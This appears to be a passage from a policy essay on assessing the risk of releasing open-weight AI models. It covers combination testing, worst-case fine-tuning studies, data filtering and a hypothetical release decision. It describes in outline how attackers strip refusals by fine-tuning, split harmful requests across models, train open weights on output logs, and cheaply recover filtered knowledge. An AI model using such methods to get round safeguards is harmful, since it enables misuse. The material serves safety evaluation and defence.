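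This method can miss unsafe combinations. In the Microsoft experiment, two open models solved the same number of tasks alone, but one benefited much more than the other from the same frontier model. Testers should therefore add a few random pairs. They should also test larger sets when the risk depends on the number of artifacts, as with LoRA variants of a secret base model.

Tse and colleagues recommend new tests when a developer materially changes its own model's training data, later training, architecture, tools or method of release. Jones and colleagues go further and call for testing throughout a model's deployment, because any new model could create a new risk. A developer that has already tested all 45 pairs among ten artifacts would have only ten more pairs to test after adding an eleventh.

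No developer can do this for every model online. Casper and colleagues describe having thousands of models to evaluate as a major obstacle, partly because tests that involve fine-tuning take a lot of computing power. A developer could group similar models and test only the strongest in each group. Tse and colleagues would also require less testing of models well below the frontier. That is reasonable for a weak general model, since attackers already have many substitutes, but a small specialized model could supply a skill that larger models lack.

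### Worst-case fine-tuning tests

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its August 2025 release cover part of this procedure. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They imagined a technically expert attacker who could spend at least $1 million on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

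Reinforcement learning cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero. The researchers then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another to solve 264 hacking puzzles. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team.

The biology version scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and below it on the rest. Training for hacking made little difference, and every model failed the simulated network attacks unless given hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" danger level, so these results supported releasing gpt-oss. The scores are now far out of date, but the method is still useful.

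Parts of the study did examine combinations. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to represent an attacker who jailbreaks o3 or divides a harmful request into harmless parts. This is a sensible upper limit for o3 alone, but o3 and gpt-oss together could do better than either if each supplied something the other lacked. The researchers also trained gpt-oss on successful hacking attempts by a precursor of o3, which tests combining open weights with a log of another model's outputs. Neither this nor their other additional hacking methods added more than four percentage points.

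Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, and acknowledged that this underestimated those models' capabilities. The comparison therefore probably understated what attackers could already do and so overstated how much gpt-oss added. They also advised developers to consider total risk as well as added risk, in case small increases built up.

A newer example is Inkling, an open-weight model that the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes tests done internally and by four outside organisations. It also describes fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small that complied with harmful requests. These versions performed about as well as existing open models on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking tasks. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

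That conclusion is about added risk, so it doesn't show that the whole set of open models is safe. Inkling is also partly a product of that set. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's final training used data from other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Neither company describes letting its altered open model consult a safeguarded hosted model during a task. Adding this test would take relatively little work, because the altered model, which takes the most work to produce, already exists. The developer could also train the altered model on the best output log available to an attacker.

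### Comparing release rules

If a combination fails the test, the developer can respond with any of the rules below. They differ in which attacks they can stop and who bears the burden.

| Rule | What it can stop | What it misses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess each release against everything available | Any combination that testers think to try | Unexpected attacks and later releases | Developers, especially those who release last |
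| Delay or reorder releases | Attacks that defenders can prepare for | Artifacts already public | Users who have to wait |
| Keep checkpoints or API features apart | Comparing versions; extracting hidden weights | Other companies' artifacts | Researchers and some customers |
| Tie usage limits to verified customers | Dividing tasks; collecting logs | Answers that customers pass on | Honest customers |
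| Share warnings between providers | Attacks spread over several companies | Models on an attacker's own computer | Customers, through lost privacy |
| Retire old versions | Attacks that need an old hosted model | Saved weights and logs | Researchers and businesses that use them |
| Filter the training data of a whole model family | Attacks that rely on what the models know | Knowledge that the attacker supplies | Scientists who need that knowledge |

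Limiting usage, sharing warnings, retiring models and separating API features work only while a company runs the model itself. Before publishing open weights, the developer has to finish its assessment, filter the training data and decide which checkpoints to withhold. Tse and colleagues suggest that websites distributing models could take over some customer checks and monitoring, but they note that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when people upload altered versions.

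Delaying a release helps only if something improves in the meantime. Software makers can fix flaws within weeks, so a short delay can reduce the danger from hacking. It does less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and protective equipment take much longer to produce. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first letting vetted security partners test the model, then widening access through an API, and publishing the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines proposes similar stages and would move to the next one only when the evidence supports it, but says it hasn't decided what evidence would be enough.

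A developer that owns both halves of a dangerous pair should publish only the more useful half, even if the other is finished first. If the other half is a log of a model's outputs, it may become safe to publish once open models are as capable as that model.

With verified access, a provider can help specialists such as virologists with research that it refuses to discuss with anonymous customers. *BioTIER* (2026) grades biological requests from harmless to catastrophic and recommends different access for different grades. Contracts for the most sensitive access should still restrict publishing the answers or using them to train models.

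Shared warnings can expose attacks split across several companies' models, and they can also help with open models. Tse and colleagues suggest that misuse of a hosted model may indicate how people are misusing similar models they have downloaded.

Retiring a hosted model makes sense when its safeguards have become the weakest in the product range. Sometimes the company only needs to keep it separate from newer models, as OpenAI did with reasoning traces.

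### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Filtering applies earlier than the other rules. A developer removes text on a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns the subject and an attacker has less hidden knowledge to recover.

The strongest evidence for this comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on biology relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents without harming the models' unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist.

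Filtering individual tokens from training data may work better than removing whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Its largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering was equivalent to about a thirtyfold reduction in computing power. Both methods became more effective as models grew.

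Weaker filtering may have no measurable effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose training data was not cut this way. Casper and colleagues conclude from this and other studies that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general attitudes such as toxicity.

Even good filtering costs little to reverse if the attacker has the removed data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in the larger models, and barely affected performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning the largest model on the removed proteins restored its performance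 on viral sequences, at a computing cost of $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

An attacker may not always need to fine-tune a model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that the internal activations of Evo 2, a DNA model trained on filtered data, could predict the effects of mutations about as well as an unfiltered model.

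Collecting the data may therefore be the harder part of the attack. O'Brien and colleagues note that their biology material came from a project that cost over $200,000. How much this difficulty protects a model depends on what else is released, because another developer could publish an output log containing what the filter removed. For the same reason, filtering has to cover a whole model family. If a company filters its small open model but not its large hosted one, answers from the large model could restore the missing knowledge.

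An attacker can also supply the knowledge during a task. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, their filtered models could use it. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, made this harder. But no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

Removing knowledge after training is an even weaker safeguard. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) reports tests on models that scored low on forbidden material at release and were then trained on related data. One model's score rose from 0.032 to 0.257 and another's from 0.112 to 0.326. A low score at release therefore gives little assurance about what a model could learn later.

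A newer approach trains models with removable parts. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) directed training on subjects such as virology and cybersecurity into separate modules. Deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. One training run could replace five separately filtered ones, and results were similar in models with up to 5 billion parameters. A developer could publish the general part and host the complete version for verified scientists.

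The researchers tested recovery with only 512 passages per subject, and they expect that an attacker with much more data could partly restore the missing skill. Because the two versions would share most of their weights, subliminal learning might also restore it. A developer should therefore check whether training the open version on the complete version's answers brings the skill back.

### Costs and responsibility

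Retiring models makes research harder to repeat. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) points out that once a provider changes a hosted model, nobody can independently replicate earlier studies of it. Withholding checkpoints also hinders research on how models learn and what fine-tuning changes. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* found that, among the studies it reviewed that fine-tuned models or examined their internals, most needed the weights. A developer can reduce these problems by archiving retired models and letting vetted researchers examine withheld checkpoints on its own computers. Researchers without the right contacts may still be left out.

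Customer checks and shared warnings create records that connect named people to sensitive questions. A journalist investigating chemical weapons might reasonably fear such a record. Providers could share only the details needed to identify linked accounts, such as payment patterns and timing, and delete them after a fixed period. They would miss more attacks this way than if they shared full conversations.

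Competition law can also be an obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals to agree on what they will sell and when. A safety pact to delay new models could look like such an agreement. Sharing evidence about an attack is easier to defend than agreeing on release dates. The companies could also send their models separately to an independent evaluator, which would test them together and tell each company only what it needed to know.

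An evaluator would also help small developers. More informative evaluations usually require more time, data, computing or access (European Commission, 2026). Ten combination tests at $10,000 each would be a minor expense for a leading laboratory but could exceed a university group's whole training budget. If a public body kept a standard collection of hosted models, open models and logs, a small developer could submit its weights for one round of tests.

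It is less clear who should be responsible for the result. Tse and colleagues say that nobody has settled who is accountable when someone modifies open weights for harm, and the question is harder when two companies are involved. Suppose one firm publishes an output log in January, and another plans to publish weights in June that would become dangerous if someone trained them on the log. The second firm should have to test the pair, because only it can still withhold its release. But the first firm helped create the danger and would otherwise bear none of the burden, so a fair rule might make it contribute to the testing.

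### A worked release decision

A hypothetical developer wants to publish the weights of Heron, a large language model. It is concerned that Heron could help with hazardous chemistry, and tests this ability with 400 problems. The attacker it considers is a skilled programmer with no chemistry training, $20,000 and one month. The danger threshold is a score of 30%, but the developer sets its limit at 25% because a real attacker may do better than its testers.

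Three relevant artifacts are already available: a safeguarded hosted model, a rival's open model and a public log of chemistry answers. The testers remove the refusals from both open models and measure each artifact alone.

| Artifact | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Hosted model | 6 |
| Output log, read as a reference | 7 |
| Rival's open model | 17 |
| Heron | 21 |

Heron passes the single-model test. The four artifacts form six possible pairs, and the developer tests five of them. It skips the pairing of the hosted model with the log because neither will carry out the harmful steps.

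| Combination | Success rate (%) | Composition gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's model and hosted model | 20 | 3 |
| Rival's model and log | 22 | 5 |
| Heron and rival's model | 21 | 0 |
| Heron and hosted model | 24 | 3 |
| Heron trained on the log | 38 | 17 |
| The three existing artifacts | 23 | 6 |
| All four artifacts | 39 | 18 |

Publishing Heron would raise the actor's best result from 23% to 39%. With 400 problems, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a result nine points over the threshold. Heron and the log account for nearly all the danger.

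That rules out several responses. Tighter limits on the hosted model would still leave the actor with 38%. A delay wouldn't remove the log from circulation. Retraining Heron on filtered data looks better. The developer first tries this on a smaller scale and estimates that an attacker with the log and some reference documents would reach 28%, which is below the danger threshold but above the developer's own limit.

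The developer decides to host Heron with safeguards and no fine-tuning, and to publish the weights of Wren, a smaller model. It tests this plan as a new set, and the tests include training Wren on the log and on Heron's answers. The best result is 24%, which is within the limit and not measurably different from the 23% already possible. Customers can use Heron, and vetted researchers can examine its weights on the developer's computers, but people who wanted to run Heron privately can't.

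Four months later, the rival publishes a stronger open model. It scores 27% alone, which passes a single-model test with a 30% threshold, but 41% after training on the log. The developer discovers this when it repeats its assessment, and it warns the rival and a government evaluator without publishing the method. The rival can't recall the weights, so the most useful response is to strengthen defences outside the models, such as checks on chemical purchases.

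Adding Heron's weights to the new set would raise the result only from 41% to 42%, so keeping them private now provides very little protection against this actor. But if Heron runs on much cheaper hardware than the rival's new model, publishing it could give nearly the same capability to people who can't afford to run that model. The developer therefore needs to repeat the test with a smaller budget, perhaps $2,000, before it releases the weights.
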